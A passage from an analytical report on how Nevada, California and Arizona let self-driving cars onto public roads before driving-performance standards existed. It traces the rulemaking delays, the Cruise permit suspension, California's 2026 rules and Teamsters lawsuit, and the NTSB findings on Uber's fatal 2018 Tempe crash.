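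The most detailed objections came from the Nevada Justice Association, which represents trial lawyers. It supported the bill's purpose but wanted the manufacturer defined as the driver whenever the car drove itself. An injured person could then sue for ordinary negligence, as after any other crash. Otherwise the victim might have to prove a product defect. Robert Eglet, speaking for the association, put the cost of an expert witness at $150,000 to $200,000. Few lawyers would take a case over a broken leg at that cost. Trial lawyers have a financial interest in easier lawsuits, but the argument is especially strong in a state without a performance standard, where more is left to the courts. The legislature did not add the definition to the chapter on autonomous vehicles.

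The committee's chairman, Richard Carrillo, won a smaller concession on a draft clause that barred licensing and registration rules that would "in any way impede" the vehicles. He said this left no room for regulation of any sort, and the sponsors agreed to "unreasonably impede", which became the wording of the final law. But that law also contains the ban on additional requirements. At the March hearing, Hunt still described the bill as requiring the department to adopt regulations, so the weaker "may" seems to have been added later.

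In June, Hunt told a Senate committee that the bill scaled back the department's regulatory authority, "including some safety standards that were previously established". The Nevada Legislature's *Minutes of the Senate Committee on Transportation* (2017) record no opposition. Waymo, General Motors, car dealers and truckers spoke in favour, and the committee approved the bill unanimously in a 25-minute meeting. The governor signed it on 16 June 2017, as TTNews' *Autonomous Vehicles in Nevada Roll Forward With New Legislation* reports, six years to the day after approving AB 511.

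Hunt had a good case that NHTSA was better placed than a state motor vehicle office to write vehicle standards. The case for dropping the state's duty before a federal driving standard existed was weaker, and nine years later there is still no such standard. The immediate loss in safety was probably small, since the DMV had never produced a measurable standard and had admitted that it could not. But Nevada lost some leverage, because while the duty stood, a legislator or a litigant could ask why the DMV had not met it, and the legislature could have responded by paying for engineers.

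### Nevada's law in 2026

Under AB 69, permission for driverless operation also no longer depends on the DMV's rules. Since 2017 the statute itself has permitted it for vehicles that meet the statute's conditions, and further rules are optional.

Under the Nevada Legislature's *Chapter 482A*, as revised in April 2026, a Level 3 car needs a switch, an indicator, a failure alert and a human operator who can take control immediately. A Level 4 or 5 car may drive with no one inside if it can reach a "minimal risk condition" after its driving system fails. The chapter defines this as a reasonably safe state, which may include a complete stop. It doesn't set a time limit, a test or a rule about where the car may stop.

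The sponsors told legislators that driverless cars would also have to be capable of obeying traffic law. The chapter imposes that requirement only on vehicles with a human operator, and its clause on empty cars refers only to the minimal risk condition. The omission may be a drafting error, but it leaves empty cars with fewer technical requirements than the sponsors described.

Anyone testing an autonomous vehicle must still show $5 million in insurance or security, and must report crashes that cause injury or more than $750 in damage. The chapter does not require a similar report for cars in ordinary use. The DMV can fine violators up to $2,500, and knowingly falsifying a document submitted to it is a crime. Cities and counties cannot add their own requirements. If the federal government adopts standards for operating autonomous vehicles, a car with a human operator may meet those standards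 and state traffic law instead of Nevada's equipment list.

A company that wants to operate driverless cars applies to the Nevada Department of Motor Vehicles, which reviews the application and issues a certificate of compliance for the vehicle's make, model and year. A ride company also needs a permit from the Nevada Transportation Authority, which regulates such companies much as it does Uber or Lyft, according to Stinnesbeck. Zoox, an Amazon subsidiary, opened free driverless rides around the Las Vegas Strip to the public in September 2025. Its vehicle has no steering wheel or pedals, so it also needed a federal exemption.

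## What happened when California barred deployment until rules were written?

A 2012 California law let companies test self-driving cars with a licensed driver at the wheel. It barred any other use until the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had approved the manufacturer under rules that did not yet exist. The legislature told the DMV to write those rules by 1 January 2015. The DMV began approving applications on 2 April 2018, 39 months late, and its rules contained no test of how well a car drove. They did create a permit that the DMV could take away, as it did from the robotaxi company Cruise in October 2023.

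### The bar in Senate Bill 1298

California's legislators shared Calo's and Smith's view of the existing law. The California Legislature's *SB 1298* (2012) begins with a finding that the state "presently does not prohibit or specifically regulate" self-driving cars and does not want to interrupt testing already under way. The Senate first passed the bill 37 to 0. The governor signed it on 25 September 2012, according to the California Legislature's *Complete Bill History* (2012).

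The bill added section 38750 to the state's Vehicle Code, with a different interim default for each kind of use:

- *Testing:* A manufacturer's employees or contractors could test a car if a licensed driver sat in the driver's seat, monitored the car and could take over immediately. The manufacturer needed $5 million in insurance or other security.
- *Everything else:* Nobody could operate the car on public roads until the manufacturer had applied to the DMV and the DMV had approved the application.

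The bar on deployment also covered testing a car with an empty driver's seat, because the testing clause required a driver. The delay therefore held up driverless testing as well as sales and taxi rides.

California gave its regulator more discretion than Nevada did. Nevada had ordered its department to set minimum safety standards, while California's DMV had to include in its rules whatever testing, equipment and performance standards it "concludes are necessary" for safe operation. The DMV had to approve an application once the applicant had satisfied it that the vehicles were safe and had met the other requirements. For driverless cars, the DMV could add requirements, but it had to hold public hearings on the rules and notify the legislature of each application. No driverless approval could take effect within 180 days of the application.

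The bar on deployment is less clear than it looks, because one clause provided that nothing in the new law would "limit or expand the existing authority" to operate self-driving cars until 120 days after the DMV adopted the required regulations. Read literally, this suspended the bar too. A company could have argued in 2013 that it was free to sell a self-driving car because no earlier law prohibited it. That argument became harder to make after the DMV adopted the first part of its rules in 2014. It also had little practical value, since no manufacturer had such a car to sell.

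Legislators knew the standards might be slow to arrive. The California Assembly Committee on Transportation's *Bill Analysis* (2012) warned that NHTSA had not begun to develop standards for self-driving cars and would probably need several years once it did. The analysis also objected that the bill let a manufacturer move from testing to public use by certifying that it had tested the technology on public roads, which gave no assurance that the technology was safe. It recommended that an independent third party develop the testing standards and evaluate the results, and that the legislature leave driverless operation for a later law. The legislature followed neither recommendation.

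The June 2012 version of the bill also guarded against delay by setting its ban on driving without a licensed person in the driver's seat to expire on 1 January 2017. Manufacturers would still have had to apply to the DMV. The final law had no such expiry date and set no consequence for a missed deadline.

### How the deadline passed

The DMV split the work in two and began with the easier part, rules for testing with a driver. It adopted these in May 2014, and they took effect in September because of the statute's 120-day delay. Autoblog (2014) reported that a one-year permit for ten vehicles and twenty drivers cost $150. Companies also had to report collisions and "disengagements", occasions when the technology fails or the driver has to take over for safety. By March 2017, 23 manufacturers were testing under these rules.

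In December 2014 the DMV announced that it would miss the deadline for the rest of the rules. According to the Los Angeles Times' *DMV delays rules for driverless cars as it seeks more input*, the agency cited safety and wanted more advice from industry, consumer groups and academics. It also pointed out that these cars had no federal safety standards and that no independent organisations tested them. The committee's analysis had described the same lack of federal standards two and a half years earlier.

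The California DMV gives the later steps in its own chronology:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 16 December 2015 | First draft of the deployment rules, followed by two workshops |
| 30 September 2016 | Revised draft, followed by a workshop in October |
| 10 March 2017 | Formal proposal, with 45 days for comment and a hearing in April |
| 11 October 2017 | First revision, with 15 days for comment |
| 30 November 2017 | Second revision, with 15 days for comment |
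| 26 February 2018 | Approval by the Office of Administrative Law, which reviews state regulations |
| 2 April 2018 | First day on which the DMV could approve applications |

The DMV took about 26 of the 39 months to decide what to propose. The formal procedure, which included comment periods and legal review, took the other 13.

While deployment was barred, California changed its mind about whether to allow driverless cars. The 2015 draft would have excluded them at first, according to CollisionWeek's *California Issues Draft Regulations for Autonomous Vehicles* (2015). The 2017 proposal let companies test and deploy them. The California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* for that proposal says the department considered prohibiting driverless tests but decided against it because the technology was advancing rapidly and companies wanted to test vehicles that could help people get about.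 If the DMV had finished on time, its first rules might well have kept driverless cars off the road.

### Evidence in place of a test

By 2017 the DMV still had no federal performance standard to apply. It considered using a demonstration test instead, in which an independent examiner would watch the car perform driving tasks and certify the result. This was close to what the Assembly committee had suggested in 2012. After two workshops the DMV dropped the idea, citing an "inability to formulate a pass/fail criteria" that every examiner would use.

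The department turned instead to documents. Under the 2017 proposal, a company that wanted to deploy a car had to:

- state the car's "operational design domain", meaning the conditions in which it was designed to drive itself, and certify that it could not drive itself anywhere else
- certify that the car met existing federal vehicle standards or had an exemption, and that its technology was designed to obey traffic law
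- explain how the car would stop if its technology failed
- report how many miles it had driven itself on public roads, how the company had tested it, what collisions and dangerous incidents had occurred, and what the company had done about their causes
- certify that the company had tested the car enough to be satisfied that it was safe

Driverless cars also needed a communication link between the passengers and a remote operator. Every applicant had to supply a plan telling police and firefighters how to deal with the vehicle.

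The last certification in the list resembles Nevada's because the company judges its own car. But the company also had to satisfy California's DMV, and the test data gave the DMV's staff specifics to question. An applicant had to disclose any crashes the car had been in as well as affirm that it was safe.

The proposal set no minimum mileage and no maximum crash rate, so a company could not know in advance how good a record it needed. The DMV's objection to independent examiners, that nobody could write pass/fail criteria for them, also applies to its own reviewers. A single DMV office would decide every case and could look at months of driving instead of one demonstration. That makes consistent decisions more likely, but the office would still have no set standard for how good a record had to be.

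The DMV also relied on a federal process that soon changed. In September 2016, NHTSA had invited manufacturers to write a safety assessment letter covering 15 subjects, and the DMV's proposal required a copy. NHTSA had not yet settled how companies should submit the letter, and a year later it replaced the letter with a voluntary self-assessment. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that NHTSA neither approves these assessments nor comments on them, and that manufacturers have tended to submit general descriptions of their products.

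### Permits from two regulators

The 2018 rules created a sequence of three permits, for testing with a driver, testing without a driver, and deployment. Companies could not charge passengers during testing. The DMV also raised its testing permit fee from $150 to $3,600, because the old fee did not cover the cost of reviewing applications and overseeing the companies.

A robotaxi company needs the DMV's approval to drive its vehicles on public roads and a second set of permits from the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates businesses that carry passengers for pay. The commission decides whether the company may carry passengers and charge them, and asks how it will keep them safe. A company that only delivers groceries needs the DMV's approval but not the commission's.

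Driverless cars spread slowly after the rules took effect. Waymo received the first permit for driverless testing in October 2018. The DMV issued the delivery company Nuro its first deployment permit in December 2020, more than eight years after the governor signed SB 1298. Waymo and Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, received deployment permits in September 2021, and Cruise began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in June 2022.

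The two regulators could make conflicting decisions. On 10 August 2023 the commission voted 3 to 1 to let Cruise and Waymo charge for rides throughout San Francisco at all hours, although city officials had objected that driverless cars were getting in the way of fire engines. Eight days later, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet while the department investigated, and Cruise agreed.

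### The Cruise suspension

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman crossing a street in central San Francisco, threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, and fled. The Cruise car braked but ran into her and stopped on top of her. Its software then misread the crash as a side impact and began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles an hour. She survived with severe injuries.

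Cruise met DMV officials the next day and showed them video of the crash. The DMV later said that the footage it saw ended when the car first stopped, that Cruise did not mention the dragging, and that it learned about the dragging from another government agency. The DMV received the full video on 13 October. Cruise replied that it had shown the whole recording at the first meeting.

Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that Cruise staff had tried to play the full video, but that a poor internet connection had probably kept DMV officials from seeing it properly. It also found that none of the staff had described the dragging aloud, and blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators. On this account, Cruise may not have edited the video, but at the meeting it failed to tell the DMV about the dragging, which was the most important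 fact about the crash.

On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and for driverless testing, with immediate effect and no end date. It relied on several grounds in its 2018 rules:

- The vehicles were "not safe for the public's operation".
- Cruise had misrepresented information about the safety of its technology.
- Cruise's conduct made further driverless testing an unreasonable risk to the public.

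Under the rules, the DMV normally had to give 15 days' notice before suspending a testing permit, but it could act at once when public safety required it. Cruise could still test with a driver in the car.

The suspension came 22 days after the crash and 11 days after the DMV had received the full video. The department did not have to show that the car had failed a technical standard, and it could not have done so, because no standard existed for what a car should do after hitting someone. A simple written rule might not have helped, because the Cruise car dragged the woman while attempting much the same manoeuvre that Nevada's 2012 rule required after a failure.

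Losing the permits damaged Cruise far more than any fine. The company stopped driverless operation across the United States within days. It also recalled 950 cars to change their software, and its chief executive resigned in November. Cruise later agreed to pay the Public Utilities Commission $112,500 for withholding information, and $500,000 in a federal criminal case over a false crash report. General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business in December 2024.

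The grounds for suspension were broad. A department that can decide for itself when a car is "not safe" could suspend a company because of public anger after a single bad crash. The finding of misrepresentation makes Cruise's suspension easier to defend, because a permit system that relies on companies' own documents cannot work if they leave out the worst facts.

### The rules of April 2026

The DMV published a draft of new rules to replace its 2018 ones in August 2024, and the new rules were approved on 28 April 2026. An early discussion draft, the California DMV's *Potential Draft Regulatory Language*, used "X" as a placeholder for the months and miles of testing required before deployment. The final rules replaced the placeholders with numbers. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026),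 a company must drive 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it can apply to deploy a driverless car. Heavy trucks must drive 500,000 miles at each stage.

The 50,000-mile requirement for cars can keep out a company with hardly any experience, but it is too low to distinguish a good driving system from a mediocre one. Kalra and Paddock's fleet of 100 cars would cover that distance in less than a day. A car that crashed at the human rate would have about a 91% chance of driving 50,000 miles without a reported crash, and one that crashed five times as often would still have about a 62% chance.

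A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Covington explains that it must address at least 14 subjects and that the DMV will evaluate its substance, with outside experts if necessary. The DMV must then find that the vehicle does not pose an "unreasonable risk" of accident, injury or death, which the rules do not define. Fourteen years after SB 1298, California still has no performance standard for automated driving, though it now has a much better way of making companies explain why they think their vehicles are safe.

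The new rules also give the DMV more ways to restrict a company without suspending its permit. It can limit the company's fleet size, speed or operating area, or keep its vehicles off the road in bad weather. In August 2023, the DMV needed Cruise's agreement to cut its fleet. Emergency officials can order driverless vehicles out of an area, and the company must direct its fleet to leave within two minutes.

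In September 2025, police in San Bruno, south of San Francisco, saw a driverless Waymo make an illegal U-turn but had no driver to ticket. Since 1 July 2026, California police have been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer, which must respond within 72 hours. The manufacturer can contest the notice, which does not create a presumption that the vehicle is unsafe, according to FindLaw's *California Code, Vehicle Code* (2025).

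The section of the Vehicle Code that created the notices also could not take effect until the DMV had issued regulations on them. The wait in 2012 hurt the companies because they could not deploy without rules, but this one favoured them because their cars stayed on the road while police lacked the new power.

### Trucks and the Teamsters' lawsuit

DiFeliciantonio (2026) reports in *Teamsters sue California over self-driving truck rules* that California had been the only state to prohibit large self-driving vehicles, partly because unions feared for drivers' jobs. SB 1298 did not mention weight. The prohibition came from the DMV's rules, which excluded vehicles above 10,000 pounds because of their size until the department removed the exclusion in 2026.

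In August, California issued the first heavy-truck testing permits to two companies, Aurora and Kodiak. Kodiak's chief executive called the regulations "a major unlock for freight innovation", as quoted in Lockridge (2026), *Autonomous Truck Testing Moves Ahead in California as Teamsters Challenge Rules*. The permits require a safety driver and keep the trucks off roads with speed limits of 25 miles an hour or less, except on a direct route between destinations, according to Popa (2026), *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*.

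On 5 August, days before the DMV issued the new rules, the Teamsters union asked a court in Alameda County to set them aside. Its main claim is that the DMV should have prepared a standardised regulatory impact assessment, a detailed economic study that California requires for any regulation with an economic impact above $50 million. The DMV estimated the cost at $5.8 million and did not prepare one. Riquelmy reports in *Union sues California over plans to fast-track autonomous trucks* that the union puts the direct cost in the first year at almost $288 million, and the total with indirect costs at almost $576 million. Much of the difference between the DMV's and the union's estimates comes from what truck companies would spend on vehicles, buildings and staff in California, which the union says the DMV ignored.

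The union also disputes the DMV's statement that the rules were unlikely to eliminate jobs, and says more than 200,000 drivers could eventually lose theirs. Teamsters California (2026) adds that the DMV failed to consider the danger to other motorists from trucks still being tested.

The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, concedes in *Teamsters built union on innovation but now they're suing to stop it* (2026) that the procedural complaint may have merit. It objects to the remedy, arguing that the union wants to restore the ban and has not asked for the missing study. The second claim seems too strong, because Riquelmy reports that the union also wants the court to declare the rules "major", which would require the DMV to do the study.

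If a court set aside the whole package, the result could be awkward for a lawsuit that appeals to public safety. Driverless trucks would stay off the road, but robotaxis would no longer be subject to the safety case, the emergency zones and the notices of noncompliance, which the same amendments introduced.

The dispute is also about who should decide. The union's leaders argued in Used Car News' *Union Group Slams Truck Regulations* that the legislature should make a change this sweeping. The DMV can reasonably argue that the legislature had already delegated the decision, because SB 1298 gave it wide power to write safety rules. But the legislature later passed bills, in 2023 and 2024, to require a human in heavy self-driving trucks, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both. The DMV's regulations then allowed these trucks to run without one. The decision may also be easy to reverse, which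 Xavier Becerra promised to do while running for governor in 2026.

### What the delay cost and what it bought

The 39-month delay probably led to few extra deaths. About 2,700 people died on California's roads in 2010. If, without the delay, driverless cars had covered one mile in every thousand and been 80% safer than human drivers, they would have prevented about two deaths a year, or seven over the 39 months. Even that estimate is high, because no company was ready to run such a fleet in 2015.

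The delay did more harm to driverless testing. In 2016 the legislature had to pass a special law so that the Contra Costa Transportation Authority, east of San Francisco, could run one driverless pilot project. According to Justia's *2023 California Code* (2023), the DMV was still developing its statewide rules, and the exception would expire once those rules took effect. Companies without a special law had to test driverless cars in other states. Waymo began driving without anyone at the wheel in Arizona in late 2017, about a year before it had permission in California. Uber had already moved its test cars to Arizona after a dispute over California's testing permit.

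The rules' lateness may have made little difference to deployment. The first deployment permit came more than two and a half years after the 2018 rules took effect, which suggests that the companies or their technology were not ready much earlier. However, the delay in writing the rules could have caused some of that gap, since a company that starts driverless testing later will also finish it later.

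The DMV learned from the extra time. It replaced a draft that excluded driverless cars with rules that admitted them, and it found that it could not write a fair demonstration test. But it did not need the delay to get its most useful gain, a permit it could suspend. In under nine months, Nevada had a licence it could suspend. California could have issued a similar permit by 2015 and added requirements as it learned, which is roughly what it did between 2018 and 2026.

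Trucks waited much longer, more than eleven years past the original deadline. Riquelmy notes that the ban led companies to develop the technology in other states, where Aurora has since shown that its trucks can run 1,000 miles without a driver. Under California's new rules, a company needs a million test miles before it can deploy a driverless truck. Only 200,000 of them have to be in California, so most of the state's evidence can come from places that already allowed the trucks.

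## What happened in Arizona, which allowed driving without waiting for rules?

From 2015, Arizona let companies drive automated cars on public roads without a permit and did not order anyone to write safety standards for them. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, near Phoenix. The governor suspended Uber's testing but added no requirements for test cars with a person inside, and in 2021 the legislature put much of the existing approach into law. Driverless taxis now serve the Phoenix area.

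### An order to support testing

Bills on self-driving cars failed in Arizona's legislature in 2012 and 2013, according to a presentation by state officials Biesty and Walker. On 25 August 2015, Governor Doug Ducey signed Executive Order 2015-09. According to the Department of Energy's *Support for Autonomous Vehicle (AV) Testing and Operation*, the order required state agencies to support the testing and operation of automated vehicles and encouraged universities to run pilot programmes. Yuma News Now reported that Ducey also told the state to remove unnecessary regulations and hurdles.

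The order contained few safety conditions. A licensed driver working for or authorised by the company had to monitor the vehicle. That person could be outside it, according to *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the report on Herzberg's death by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents. Companies did not have to apply for permission or report on their tests. The state's transport department could add rules if they were needed to support the vehicles, but did not have to. Arizona's interim default was therefore "allowed unless stopped", with no standards in development and no deadline for setting them.

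Despite its name, the order's Self-Driving Vehicle Oversight Committee was meant to advise the department and help the technology advance. The department later said the committee aimed to create "the most supportive environment possible" for developers while also promoting public safety. When Herzberg died, Arizona still had no special requirements for test cars with a person inside.

### Uber's move from San Francisco

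On 14 December 2016 Uber began offering rides in self-driving Volvos in San Francisco without a California testing permit. It argued that its cars needed constant human supervision and so fell outside the state's definition of an autonomous vehicle. California's DMV disagreed, and a week later it revoked the registrations of 16 cars. Uber then trucked the cars to Arizona rather than get the permit, which cost $150 and came with reporting duties.

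The Arizona Department of Transportation's *Statement on Uber relocating self-driving vehicle testing to Arizona* (2016) said that part of the state's appeal was that "there are no special permits or licensing required". It also said that nothing in state law prevented testing, which is the view of existing law that Calo and Smith had taken. Ducey welcomed the cars "with open arms and wide open roads", a phrase that Splinter's *Former Uber-Loving Governor Bans Their Self-Driving Car Tests After Fatal Crash* quoted 15 months later.

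Uber got a California permit in 2017, and by March 2018 it was testing in San Francisco again, as well as in Pittsburgh, Toronto and two Arizona cities. Its Tempe centre had 40 test cars and 254 vehicle operators, the employees who sat at the wheel and watched the system drive.

### The written statements of 2018

Ducey signed a second order, 2018-04, on 1 March 2018. Waymo had by then been driving in Arizona for several months with nobody at the wheel, so this rule also followed the practice. A company that wanted to run a car with no person inside now had to give the transport department a written statement that the car:

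- met federal vehicle standards or had an exemption from them
- would reach a "minimal risk condition", such as a complete stop, if its driving system failed
- could obey traffic law, with the company liable to a citation if it did not
- met the state's registration, licensing and insurance requirements

The order also directed the state police to develop procedures for dealing with driverless cars in emergencies. A company could lose its permission if it broke the law, but the NTSB found that the department had no process for checking whether companies' statements were accurate.

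Voice Media Group's *Arizona Will No Longer Be the Wild West for Testing Self-Driving Cars*, published in a Phoenix newspaper, overstated the order's effect. Companies testing with a person in the car only had to follow the law that applied to everyone. Uber always had an operator in the car, so it never submitted a statement. The order treated a human at the wheel as a sufficient safeguard, but that safeguard failed 17 days later.

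### The death of Elaine Herzberg

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself along a lit road in Tempe with one operator on board. Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 350 feet away and travelling at 44 miles an hour.

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. It predicted an object's path from the object's type and a record of its earlier positions. Whenever it reclassified the object, it discarded the record and started again. The NTSB's reconstruction shows that it therefore treated her steady walk across the road as a series of new objects. Its design also did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

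| Seconds before impact | Classification | Prediction or action |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between standing still and travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
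| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; the software recognises an emergency and holds back braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | The pause ends; an alert sounds and the car plans to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | – | The operator takes the wheel |

Uber built in the one-second pause because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. In an emergency, the software waited while it checked the hazard and gave the operator time to take over, but it did not alert the operator when the pause began. After the pause, the car would brake firmly only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it would slow gradually and would not brake hard to soften the impact. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour.

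Removing the pause would probably not have prevented the crash. Uber limited deceleration to 7 metres per second squared and let it increase by no more than 5 metres per second squared each second. The car needed 1.4 seconds to reach that limit, but only 1.2 seconds remained before impact. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that it would still have hit her at about 30 miles an hour. The more serious failure came in the four seconds before that, when the software kept discarding the evidence that she was crossing.

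The Volvo's own emergency braking might have prevented the crash, but Uber had designed its system to turn that braking off during self-driving because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. Its system avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed ideal sensors. However, Thatcham Research, a British organisation, tested a standard car on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly.

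### The operator and the company

The operator was streaming a television show on a phone. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the phone, once for 26.5 seconds. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and looked up about one second before it. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond in time to prevent the crash.

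The Board treated this as a predictable failure as well as a personal one. People watch a machine less closely the better it works, an effect known as automation complacency. The operator had completed the same route 73 times in self-driving mode.

Uber had made the problem worse. In autumn 2017 it cut the number of people in each car from two to one, which allowed it to run more cars. It had cameras facing its operators but rarely reviewed the video, even though occasional checks had caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy in under a year. It had no safety division, no formal safety plan and no manager solely responsible for the risks of road testing. It trained its operators to expect people crossing outside crosswalks, whom they met regularly, but did not design its software to account for them.

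The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system. It listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, Herzberg's crossing while impaired by drugs, and the Arizona transport department's "insufficient oversight". The Board, which does not assign legal blame, also found that Arizona fell short in protecting the public because it had no safety-focused approval process and did not create one after the crash.

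### Four recommendations, none adopted as written

The NTSB asked Arizona to require anyone testing automated vehicles to submit an application that included a plan for managing crash risk and inattentive operators. It also wanted a group of experts to evaluate each application before the state issued a permit. Arizona Public Radio (2019) reported that a spokesman for Ducey said the state appreciated the Board's work and would review the recommendations. In February 2021 the NTSB (2021) still listed both recommendations as awaiting a response.

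The Board asked NHTSA to make its voluntary safety self-assessments mandatory and to evaluate them. Only 16 developers had submitted one, while 62 held California testing permits. NHTSA (2020) declined, replying that developers had not agreed on how to evaluate such information and that voluntary disclosure was the quickest way to advance transparency and safety. It asked the Board to classify its response as acceptable, but the Board classified it as unacceptable.

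NHTSA and the NTSB disagreed about how much a regulator can do before a technical standard exists. NHTSA was right that there was no agreed measure of how well a car perceives its surroundings. The NTSB accepted this, but argued that a regulator could still judge whether a company had adequate safeguards for testing. Even without a performance standard, a reviewer could have asked Uber who checked the camera footage and what had replaced the Volvo's emergency braking.

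The NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* lists closing dates for the related recommendations to Uber and the national association of motor vehicle administrators, but not for those to Arizona or NHTSA.

### Suspension, prosecution and the 2021 statute

Uber halted road testing in every city the day after the crash. On 26 March Ducey directed the transport department to suspend the company's testing in Arizona. Fox 5 NY's *Governor directs ADOT to suspend Uber's ability to test autonomous cars* quotes his letter, in which he called the crash "an unquestionable failure" to meet his expectation that companies put public safety first. He cited a disturbing police video but did not identify a broken rule. The state was able to stop a company's testing within eight days of the crash, but it used that power only after a death.

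Uber closed its Tempe operation in May 2018. It resumed testing in Pittsburgh that December with two people in each car, a top speed of 25 miles an hour and Volvo's emergency braking switched on. It had also removed the one-second pause and changed the software to account for people crossing outside crosswalks. Aurora, the company now testing trucks in California, later acquired Uber's self-driving unit.

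Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family soon after the crash. In March 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and was sentenced to three years of supervised probation. Only she faced criminal punishment, although the NTSB had called her inattention a typical effect of automation and Uber had failed to guard against it.

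In response to the crash, Ducey ordered the creation of an Institute of Automated Mobility in October 2018 to study the technology and recommend policies. The Arizona Legislature then passed *House Bill 2813* (2021) with support from both parties. The bill wrote much of the 2018 order into statute, according to the Arizona Department of Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Testing and Operating in the State of Arizona*. It also barred any other law from prohibiting automated vehicles or requiring a human driver in a fully autonomous one, according to a committee summary by the Arizona House of Representatives.

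The statute made enforcement more formal. To suspend a vehicle's registration, the department gathers evidence, asks the owner for information, gives notice and holds a hearing, and a court can review the result. This protects companies from arbitrary decisions, but it looks slower than Ducey's letter. The department can act immediately when a company fails to submit the required documents, according to the Arizona Department of Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Testing and Operating WITHOUT Driver*. Those documents now include a plan for how police should interact with the vehicle.

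### Phoenix in late 2026

Waymo runs the main driverless taxi service in the Phoenix area. For three years passengers could also order its cars through Uber's app, but that arrangement had ended by June 2026 (Popa, 2026, *Waymo and Uber quietly part ways in Phoenix*). By September Waymo's service had spread to 14 cities, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). Tesla was expected to follow in Phoenix "soon", according to *Robotaxis in Phoenix have the lowest crash rate among major US cities* (Archer, 2026).

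In November Waymo paused freeway rides in Phoenix and four other markets. California's DMV had just barred Waymo's robotaxis from state highways after the cars repeatedly entered construction zones, according to Focal News' *Waymo Halts Freeway Robotaxi Service in Phoenix and Other Markets* (2026).

Arizona appears to have added no significant requirements for automated cars since 2021. The transport department's timeline lists only one later law, a 2022 act on low-speed electric vehicles that carry no people.

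### Did the crash show that the policy failed?

The argument that Arizona's approach failed is that Uber's mistakes were ordinary. The NTSB recommended an application process that would have required a plan for inattentive operators, and Uber had no adequate one. Pennsylvania had no testing guidance before the crash. It published some in July 2018 and told the NTSB that Uber's conduct had strongly influenced the guidance. For tests above 25 miles an hour, Pennsylvania asked for a second person in the car or extra training for a single operator. Although the process was voluntary, all six companies that applied had to supply more information before they received a permit.

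But California's permit had not exposed the same problems, even though Uber was testing there in March 2018 and its whole fleet of Volvos used the software that failed in Tempe. California required trained operators who actively monitored the car, which Uber's own policy also required on paper. A permit system as light as California's might therefore have changed little in Tempe. There is no comparison of similar companies under different state rules, and the NTSB acknowledged that no comprehensive study had measured whether state testing rules improve safety. The crash shows that Arizona had no procedure for finding Uber's weaknesses beforehand, but it is unknown whether a reviewer would have found them.

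### Does the later record show that it worked?

Years of driverless service and the low crash rate in Archer's headline are good evidence about the cars in Phoenix, but much weaker evidence about Arizona's policy. Waymo operates in California too, under stricter rules, so its own engineering and caution may explain most of its record. Phoenix also has well-maintained roads and little snow or heavy rain, advantages that Smart Cities Dive noted in 2018.

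Waymo's success does not show how a permissive policy handles a careless company, which matters most in judging one. In 2019 the NTSB warned that other developers could still test in Arizona exactly as Uber had. To judge the policy, researchers would need to know about near misses as well as crashes, and about companies that came to Arizona because they could not have met another state's requirements. They would also have to separate Arizona's influence from that of its neighbours, since a California decision led Waymo to take its cars off Phoenix's freeways.

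## What protects the public while standards are missing?

Nevada, California and Arizona let cars drive themselves before anyone had written a test of how well they drove. The states relied on other safeguards instead, and federal officials added more. Certification and permits apply before a car reaches the road, while backup drivers and speed limits reduce the damage it can do there. Insurance, crash reports and recalls mostly help after something has gone wrong.

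### Self-certification

American manufacturers certify their own cars, and NHTSA checks afterwards by testing some models and investigating complaints. This costs the government little and delays nobody. It can also catch faults that a standard describes, because a manufacturer whose car fails the test has to recall it.

A certificate does not protect the public from faults that no standard covers. A robotaxi's certificate covers its brakes, seat belts and lights, but not whether it stops for a child. NHTSA's *Technical Translation Research; Request for Comment* (2025) describes a project that examined how 81 federal standards apply to unusual vehicle designs. The agency has since proposed changes to several of these standards. For example, a vehicle without manual controls would no longer need a gear display or windscreen wipers. The changes would make new designs easier to certify, but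 none would add a test of how the vehicle drives.

### Exemptions from vehicle standards

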